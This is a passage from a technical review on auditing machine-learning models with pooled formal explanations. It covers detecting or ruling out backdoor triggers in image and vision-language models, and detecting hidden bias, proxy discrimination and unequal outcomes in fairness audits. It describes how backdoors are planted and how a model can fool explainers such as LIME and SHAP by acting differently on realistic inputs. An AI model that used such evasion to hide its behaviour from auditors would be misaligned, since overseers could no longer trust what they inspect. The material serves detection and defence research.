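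Some of this noise comes from irrelevant classes. A pixel may be in the reason for a 3 only because it distinguishes a 3 from an 8. To reduce this noise, the auditor could look for minimal sets that rule out just one suspected target class. The derivation still holds for these sets. ViTaX, the tool by Wang and colleagues, also focuses on one alternative class, but it checks only small changes, and most triggers are larger.

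Weaker guarantees break the derivation:

- Dataset-restricted reasons can omit the trigger, as they omitted the tag for the 50 negative radiographs.
- A distance-restricted reason can miss a trigger that changes the image by more than the chosen distance, because the duality that Huang and Marques-Silva prove for such reasons covers only smaller changes.
- A probabilistic reason can treat the trigger as a rare exception. If pixels are black or white with equal probability, a given nine-pixel pattern comes up once in 512 draws. A set that ignores the patch could then preserve the class 99.8% of the time. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves a duality for probabilistic reasons too, but it involves only feature sets that change the class with more than a certain probability.

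Some triggers also have no particular location. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives the example of a blended trigger, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image:

$$\pi(\mathbf{x}) = (1-\alpha)\mathbf{x} + \alpha\boldsymbol{\tau}$$

where α is small. The derivation then says only that each reason contains at least one pixel that the blend changes, and the blend changes nearly all of them. The attacks used to test a detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) include a sinusoidal signal, a slight warp of the image and a trigger that differs from image to image. Counting pixels or patches would be of little use against any of these.

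### Ruling a trigger out

The derivation may be more useful for ruling out a trigger than for detecting one. If a whole-space reason for an image's classification contains no pixel from a patch, changing that patch cannot change the classification, so no trigger there can force a different class on every image.

This also works for triggers that sometimes fail. If a trigger changes 90% of the decisions on images outside its target class, at least 90% of the reasons for those decisions must include one of its pixels. So if 30% of the reasons avoid a patch, no trigger in that patch can change more than 70% of the decisions. An auditor who suspects a single patch can skip the reasons and use one solver query per image to check whether any content of the patch changes the class while the rest of the image stays fixed.

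These checks treat each image separately, so they can't distinguish a trigger from a patch that needs a different pattern for each image. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, check whether one pattern can work on several images at once. For each position of the patch, their program works out the conditions a pattern must satisfy to send each image to the target class. It then combines the conditions and uses a solver to check whether any pattern satisfies them all. If the solver rules this out at every position, no trigger of that size works on the whole set of images.

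They tried this with 3 × 3 triggers on 51 networks that had learned to classify MNIST digits from clean data. With ten possible target classes, this made 510 tasks, each with up to 100 images. The program proved that no trigger existed in 455 of them (89%). The rest were undecided, either because a trigger existed or because the program's bounds were too loose.

A trigger that fails on one of the 100 images could still work on most others, so Pham and Sun added a statistical test. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on every image in a random set of five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If such a trigger exists, at most about 41% of these sets can have no trigger that works on all five images. If the program proves that clearly more than 41% have none, the auditor can reject, at a chosen error rate, the hypothesis that a 90% trigger exists. The test ruled out such triggers for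 all ten classes in three of six small networks and for nine classes in a fourth.

Pham and Sun also poisoned the training data of 45 networks with a white square in one corner. Their program recovered the exact square from 33 of them. In the other 12, the attack itself had failed, for example because the network assigned every image to the target class.

#### Why finding a trigger is harder than finding a reason

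In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that deciding whether a patch can hold a trigger is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if each pixel has a finite list of possible values. A program has to search for a pattern and prove that it works on every input. Checking whether a set of pixels is sufficient requires only that kind of proof, without the search.

Wurm concludes that no polynomial number of robustness queries can answer the question for every network, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be equal. Deletion uses one query of the same difficulty per feature. Pooling a manageable number of reasons therefore can't be a complete test for backdoors, however the auditor combines them.

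Wurm also discusses Goldwasser and colleagues' result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find. This is consistent with the derivation, because computing whole-space reasons for a neural network isn't efficient in general.

### Recovering triggers and clustering activations

Most established defences search for a trigger directly, without formal proof. Neural Cleanse, which *DeBUGCN* (2025) summarises, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images to each class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Another defence, activation clustering, groups images by their activations in the network's last hidden layer, but it needs access to the poisoned training data.

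TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested defences on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call recovering the trigger arguably the most successful approach, but warn that these methods assume a small, consistent trigger and can require a lot of computation. In four rounds of image classification in 2020 and 2021, one team's methods distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92. Another team scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds.

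Gradient-based searches can also report triggers that no attacker could use. Wurm gives an example that amounts to a network that takes one pixel as input and outputs the target class when that pixel is mid-grey, but not when it is black or white. If real inputs are only black or white, the network has no trigger, but a search over continuous values will report mid-grey as one. Sufficient reasons have the same weakness if their guarantee covers pixel values that real inputs can't take.

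### Experiments with explanations

No published experiment appears to pool formal sufficient reasons to detect a backdoor. The closest work pools attribution maps and avoids the original obstacle by explaining classes that the model didn't predict.

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) computes a map for every class on each clean image. The map for a class shows which pixels would raise that class's score if they changed. For the backdoor's target class, those pixels should include the trigger's location, even though the trigger is absent. The method looks for a class whose maps highlight only a few pixels, close together, and stay the same from image to image. It combines these three properties into one number per class and flags a class if its number is far enough below the median.

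The NeuronInspect paper compares its method with Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored traffic-sign networks, which differ in the trigger's pattern, position and size. The table shows the number of networks for which each method flagged the target class and no other.

| Trigger size in pixels | NeuronInspect | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
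| 12 × 12 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 14 × 14 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

NeuronInspect took 54 seconds per network, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. It also detected a translucent trigger that covered the whole image, but the anomaly score of 2.24 was only just above the threshold of 2.

Consistency across images was the most informative of the three properties. By itself it flagged the target class and two non-target classes, while neither of the other properties flagged any class. This supports pooling, because no single map could show that consistency. But the evidence about false alarms is limited. Huang and colleagues report only one clean network for each dataset, and the clean MNIST network scored 1.77, close to the threshold.

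In TrojAI, one team pooled explanations of agents that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. For many clean situations, they measured how small changes in the agent's observations would affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. They trained a classifier on these measurements from known clean and backdoored agents, then used it to detect backdoors in new agents. It reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 without retuning in a later round with new environments. A similar approach using attribution maps reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on detectors of malicious PDF files.

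These are the strongest results for pooled explanations, but both methods, like Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, needed a set of models already known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues add that attribution may not work for tasks such as object detection, where triggers usually don't produce a clear anomaly in the attribution maps.

Explanation can be much easier once an input with the trigger is found. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a detector tested on Qwen3-VL flagged all 500 prompts containing a trigger word and 2.6% of clean prompts. Attribution then ranked the trigger word first in 499 of the 500. Results are less encouraging for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) found that explanations of graphs with a trigger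 sometimes isolated it, sometimes mixed it with clean parts and sometimes missed most of its edges. Combining seven measures of the explanation process separated backdoored graphs from clean ones better than the explanations alone did.

### Planted or learned?

Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. In one of the networks that Pham and Sun trained on clean data, their program found two patterns that each sent at least 80% of images to a single class. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and report that models often develop them by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit them in the same way as planted triggers.

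Sufficient reasons can't distinguish the two cases either, because they depend only on the function the model computes. To show that someone planted the trigger, the auditor would need evidence from outside the model, such as altered images in the training set.

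## What do pooled reasons add to a fairness audit?

A developer can hide a bias from an auditor just as an attacker can hide a trigger. An auditor who relies on LIME or SHAP is easy to deceive because these tools run the model on artificial variations of a real record, many of which don't describe a plausible person. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this with a classifier that detects whether an input looks realistic, then uses a biased model for realistic inputs and an unbiased one for the rest. Real people therefore get biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly explain the unbiased model.

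### A bias hidden from LIME and SHAP

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* tests whether pooled sufficient reasons reveal a bias of this kind. The experiment uses records of 6,172 Florida defendants from COMPAS and 1,000 loan applicants from German Credit. On COMPAS, the biased model uses only race and the innocent model uses made-up features. On German Credit, the biased model uses only gender and the innocent model uses the loan rate as a share of income. For each test record, the researchers computed every sufficient reason with MARCO, scored the features with the responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, and noted which feature ranked first.

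The table shows how often race or gender ranked first. The first number comes from the main run, and the number in brackets is the average over ten versions of the dataset.

| Data and attack | Attacked tool | Responsibility | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, against LIME | 0% (0%) | 92.1% (91%) | 84.5% (83%) |
| COMPAS, against SHAP | 41.6% (24%) | 94.6% (93%) | 86.7% (84%) |
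| German Credit, against LIME | 0% (0%) | 100% (60%) | 100% (53%) |
| German Credit, against SHAP | 0% (2%) | about 87% or more (25%) | about 87% or more (18%) |

On COMPAS, the indices clearly did better than LIME and SHAP. Most of the records where race did not rank first aren't failures, because race did not decide their predictions. The detector was only about 85% accurate on test data, so it sent some real records to the innocent model.

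The responsibility index gave race the highest scores, but it also ranked each made-up feature first on about 60% of the records. The other two indices ranked a made-up feature first on about 15%. The responsibility index's figure is high because tied features all count as first. Suppose there is one made-up feature, and both it and the defendant's race point to "high risk". Fixing both guarantees the output whichever model handles the input, so together they are sufficient and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

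The German Credit results are much weaker than the main run suggests. Over ten versions of the dataset, gender still ranked first on 18% to 25% of records under the attack on SHAP, depending on the index, and the innocent feature ranked first on 15% to 23%. An auditor could not have told from these numbers which feature the biased model used.

The test was also favorable to formal explanations. The researchers had planted the bias, knew the classifier's structure and could list every reason. All the experiments together took about 24 hours of computing on a laptop. An auditor who suspected race could have changed only the race on real records and run the classifier again. The output would have changed as long as the detector still accepted the edited records as realistic. So the experiment shows an advantage over LIME and SHAP, but not over this simpler test. Sufficient reasons would help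 more if the auditor did not know which attribute to suspect.

### Fairness when features constrain each other

The simple test has a formal version for whole classifiers, called fairness through unawareness. Cooper and Bousdira's sources for it include Ignatiev and colleagues' 2020 work on formal fairness. A classifier passes exactly when it is unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. A solver can check this for every possible input in a single query by searching for two people who differ only in protected features but get different decisions. An auditor who only wants to know whether the classifier uses gender directly therefore doesn't need a pool of reasons.

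The test can give the wrong result when some combinations of features are impossible. Suppose a company's classifier awards a bonus according to (male ∧ goals) ∨ (female ∧ goals), where "goals" means that the employee reached their goals. Changing only "male" from 1 to 0 creates an employee who is neither male nor female, and the bonus disappears, so the test flags the rule as unfair. If every real employee is one or the other, the rule rewards everyone who reached their goals. The same false alarm can arise whenever developers encode a category as several yes-or-no features.

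Cooper and Bousdira instead judge a decision by its reasons under the known constraints, after pruning by coverage. A reason is fair if it contains no protected feature. They call a decision existentially fair if at least one of its reasons is fair, universally fair if all are, and unfair if none are.

#### Two reversed verdicts

In one of their examples, a training course is free for anyone who is neither employed nor on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. For an unemployed person who is not on leave, the only whole-space reason contains both features, so the decision looks unfair. But only employees can be on maternity leave, so being unemployed is sufficient by itself and the decision is fair.

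An adoption example shows the opposite. An agency considers whether the child shares the first parent's race (s₁), whether the child shares the second parent's race (s₂), and whether the parents share a race with each other (s). Cooper and Bousdira assume that the agency may favour parents of the child's race but may not discriminate against mixed-race couples, so only s is protected. The agency approves a couple if both parents share the child's race, or if neither does but the parents share a race with each other.

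When all three people are the same race, the only whole-space reason for approval is {s₁, s₂}, which looks fair. But if two of the three statements are true, the third must be too, so only five kinds of family are possible.

| s₁, s₂, s | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | approve |
| 0, 0, 1 | approve |
| 1, 0, 0 | reject |
| 0, 1, 0 | reject |
| 0, 0, 0 | reject |

The agency approves exactly the couples whose partners are of the same race. Under the constraint, {s} is sufficient and covers two kinds of family, while {s₁, s₂} covers one. Pruning keeps only {s}, and the decision is unfair.

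Pruning helps here because the adoption constraint is true of every possible family. Over the 100 radiographs, pruning removed the hospital tag from the reasons of a classifier that relied on it, because the tag and opacity happened to be linked in that sample.

#### Three definitions of a fair classifier

A classifier is universally fair if all its decisions are universally fair, and existential fairness is defined the same way. A third definition, constrained unawareness, requires the classifier to make the same decision for any two people who satisfy the constraints and differ only in protected features. Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies constrained unawareness. The converses can fail, but only when a constraint links protected features to unprotected ones.

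Suppose the agency approves a couple only if both parents are of the child's race. Every decision has a fair reason. For example, a mixed-race couple can be rejected because at least one parent's race differs from the child's. But {s} is also a reason for rejecting that couple, because no mixed-race couple can meet the rule. The classifier is therefore existentially fair but not universally fair. It would be universally fair if the rule required only one parent of the child's race.

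An example about parental leave shows how the other two definitions differ. A company allows employees to work from home if they recently took parental leave, except for part-time employees who took it both before and after the birth. Women at this company must take both kinds of leave or neither, and part-time men may not take both. The rule doesn't mention gender, but it excludes every part-time woman and accepts every part-time man who took leave.

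For a part-time woman who took both kinds of leave, one minimal reason is {part-time, leave before, leave after} and the other is {female, part-time}. The second reason covers all part-time women, so pruning keeps only that reason and the decision is unfair. Constrained unawareness detects no unfairness, because changing a person's gender cannot change the output of a rule that ignores gender.

The classifier therefore doesn't rely on gender, even though gender appears in the only remaining reason. The reason shows that, among possible employees, being a part-time woman guarantees a refusal. This is closer to a finding about outcomes than about which features the classifier uses, and an auditor should report it that way.

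#### The cost of checking

A solver can test constrained unawareness with one query, and Cooper and Bousdira prove that the problem is coNP-complete. The definitions based on reasons are harder to check. To check existential fairness, a program has to show that every person has a fair reason that no unfair reason strictly subsumes. As a formula, this condition switches between "for all" and "there exists" up to three times, compared with two for universal fairness. These counts are upper bounds on the difficulty, and the paper contains no experiments.

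If a person's unprotected features never reveal a protected one, constrained unawareness and existential fairness are equivalent, so one query is enough to check both.

An auditor might also try to avoid these complications by adding maternity leave to the protected list. Cooper and Bousdira agree that this is natural, but warn against adding every feature that a constraint links to gender. For example, maternity leave requires employment, but that is not a reason to make employment a protected feature.

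### A reason that applies only to men

A reason that omits gender may still apply to only one gender. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use this to define proxies. Let K be the known constraints and Φ a condition on other features, which they call the context. A feature q is a proxy for the protected attribute p if, for some values of the two,

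$$K, \Phi \not\models (p = \nu_p) \quad \text{and} \quad K, \Phi, (q = \nu_q) \models (p = \nu_p)$$

where ⊨ means "implies". The context alone does not reveal the protected attribute, but the context and the proxy together do. At least one real person must also fit the description. The published definition prints the second condition with a negation, but the accompanying text and a later proof require the version given here.

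Their example comes from a simplified version of German Credit in which all the applicants who were single and wanted to buy a car were men. The purpose of the loan is therefore a proxy for gender among single applicants. A simple neural network rates Yahya, an applicant, as a good credit risk, and the sufficient reason is his age, his savings, the duration of his credit, the purpose (a car) and his being single. This reason does not include gender, but all the applicants it covers are men.

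Sonna and Grastien call such a reason a factor of proxy discrimination. They extend Darwiche and Hirth's definition so that a decision is biased if each of its reasons either contains the protected attribute or applies to only one group. They classify Yahya's decision as biased on this basis, although they report only one of the decision's reasons. If the decision had another reason that also applied to women, it would not be biased under their definition.

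The constraint is also doubtful. Sonna and Grastien learned it from the dataset, and another applicant in their paper, Hawa, is a single woman who wants a car loan. A whole-space reason applies to everyone with the listed values, so the classifier would also rate a woman who matched Yahya on all five features as a good risk. The concern is that few women may have those values.

To address that concern, Sonna and Grastien look for an equivalent reason for women. They keep Yahya's age, savings and duration, and replace "car" and "single" with "female" and "not single". The network also rates women with these values as good risks, so they conclude that the decision about Yahya is fair. Their conclusion depends on someone supplying a mapping between equally creditworthy men and women.

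An auditor with a pool of reasons could look for proxies more systematically by checking which people each frequent reason covers. This check would find Yahya's reason, which a count of reasons that contain gender would miss. The check is less reliable for reasons that cover few people. If two thirds of applicants are men, a reason that covers five people at random has a 13% chance of covering only men.

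### Unequal outcomes without direct use

Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, pool counterfactual explanations instead, and compare them between groups. They first look for direct use by changing only the protected attribute of each person with an unfavorable decision. To study indirect effects, they train a new model without the attribute. They then change each remaining feature by itself, trying up to ten common categories or the deciles of a numerical feature, and record whether the decision becomes favorable. The score of feature j is

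$$\mathrm{PreCoF}(j) = \mathrm{CoF}(j, s) - \mathrm{CoF}(j, ns)$$

where CoF is the share of unfavorable decisions that changing j alone can reverse, s is the protected group and ns is everyone else. In terms of sufficient reasons, CoF is the share of those decisions for which j is necessary, at least among the values tried.

They illustrate this with ten students and a model that predicts "fail" for anyone who goes to School 2 or has a low IQ. It predicts that four of the five girls and three of the five boys will fail, although only two of the girls actually fail. The table compares CoF with the mean formal feature attribution (FFA) of the same decisions.

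| Students predicted to fail | School, CoF | IQ, CoF | School, mean FFA | IQ, mean FFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 girls | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 boys | 33% | 33% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gender appears in no sufficient reason because the model doesn't use it. An auditor who stopped there would miss the unequal outcomes. Splitting the scores by gender reveals both the difference and the feature behind it, under either measure.

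One of the boys goes to School 2 and has a low IQ. No single change can help him, so he contributes nothing to either CoF score, but he has two sufficient reasons, {School} and {IQ}. This difference matters in a real COMPAS dataset, where every feature had a higher CoF among defendants who were not African American, because those with unfavorable predictions were closer to the decision boundary. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, so sufficient reasons also cover the people far from the boundary.

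#### Removing the attribute

The results on real data show that direct use of the protected attribute can have little relation to unequal outcomes. In the table, "changed decisions" counts the unfavorable decisions that become favorable when only the protected attribute changes, first for the protected group and then for everyone else. The gaps are differences between the groups' rates of favorable decisions, in percentage points.

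| Data and protected group | Changed decisions | Gap, all features | Gap, attribute removed | Gap, top PreCoF feature also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 13, 1 | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 (marital status) |
| Juvenile reoffending, foreigners | 7, 0 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 (national group) |
| Violent crime, Black communities | 0, 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 (births to unmarried parents) |
| School grades, girls | 0, 3 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 (school) |
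| Bar exam, non-white students | 45, 3 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 (admission test score) |

The school data are the clearest case. The model that used gender treated three boys worse than it would have treated otherwise identical girls, yet it gave girls fewer favorable predictions overall. Removing gender stopped the model from using it directly but nearly tripled the gap between girls and boys. Girls have higher average grades, but more of them attend the school with the lower average, and without gender the model could no longer correct for this.

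Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, explain how removing an attribute can shift its influence to a proxy. Suppose that biased clerks set interest rates according to

$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$$

where x₁ is the applicant's salary and z encodes race. The zip code x₂ has no influence on the rate, but its correlation with race is r. A model trained on the clerks' decisions without race learns

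$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$$

if the variables are on comparable scales and salary is unrelated to the other two. The more closely the zip code tracks race, the more the model uses it.

If the bank applied a cut-off to these rates to make yes-or-no decisions, the zip code would appear in no whole-space reason for the clerks' rule but could appear in many for the new model. An auditor with access to both could see that the zip code had replaced race. An auditor with only the new model would know that it uses the zip code, but not that this use came from past discrimination.

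#### What group statistics miss

Group outcome rates have the opposite weakness. Suppose a company hires only the men who pass a test and the women who fail it, and half of each group passes. Both groups have a hiring rate of 50%, so the gap is zero. But changing any applicant's gender reverses the decision, so every sufficient reason contains gender.

Group statistics can also attribute a gap to a feature that didn't cause it, or miss the one that did. One established method calculates how much of a gap a chosen feature can explain. Goethals and colleagues apply it to their example of ten students and find that hobbies explain the whole gap in predictions, because the boys and girls have different hobbies. But the model doesn't use hobbies, so they don't appear in any sufficient reason.

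Pooled reasons can help a court identify which features to ask about, but the court must still decide whether using those features is justified. Grabowicz and colleagues describe graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to departments that admitted fewer people, and the process was judged legal. US law allows some unequal outcomes if there is a business necessity. Under EU law, a court similarly considers whether using the feature is necessary and proportionate.

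### What access does the auditor need?

| Test | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Group outcome rates | recorded decisions | each person's group |
| Changing only the protected attribute | runs on chosen inputs | a list of protected attributes |
| PreCoF | runs on chosen inputs | each person's group, and large enough groups |
| Fairness through unawareness for all inputs | full description | a solver |
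| Pooled whole-space reasons | full description | a solver and a dataset |
| Reasons under constraints | full description | a solver, a dataset and reliable constraints |

Small groups can rule out even the simpler tests. Goethals and colleagues left out German Credit because each group would have had too few unfavorable decisions in the test set. The three indices were also unstable on German Credit, which is another reason not to draw conclusions from a single split of that dataset.

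An owner who doesn't want to release the model could offer to compute the reasons instead. Goethals, Martens and Calders warn in *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* that owners can choose among valid explanations to conceal bias, and argue that independent auditors should compute the explanations. In the college admissions example, an owner could explain Lisa's admission with {GPA, exam} and never mention {GPA, rich}. The owner could produce such reasons automatically by trying to delete the protected features first when computing each reason.

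This trick cannot hide a biased decision unless the owner gives a false reason, because every reason for a biased decision includes a protected feature (Darwiche and Hirth's Theorem 4). An auditor who receives one genuine whole-space reason for every decision can therefore still count the biased ones correctly if the owner removed protected features wherever possible. If there is only one protected feature, the owner can do this by trying to delete it first. If there are several, the owner might drop one and keep another unnecessarily, which would make the count too high.

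The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, even if the model doesn't use that information. Goethals and colleagues note that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) restrict the collection and use of sensitive attributes. Without these attributes, an auditor could compute sufficient reasons but could not compare them between groups or discover that a reason covers only men.

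If the auditor can only run the model, newer methods are designed to use a limited number of queries efficiently. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes queries that pair inputs from different groups. Its "bias probes" measure the overall difference in prediction rates between groups and profile how that difference varies with features such as income or age. According to the paper, these profiles measure neither feature importance nor causal effects. They can show where the groups' prediction rates differ across income levels, but not whether the model relies on income there.

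No 2025 or 2026 audit of a deployed system appears to have pooled sufficient reasons. The closest is the mental health study by Sonna, Momo and Grastien, who had full access to the network they examined. An outside auditor would also have to check that the model the owner hands over is the one in use, for example by comparing its outputs with recorded decisions.
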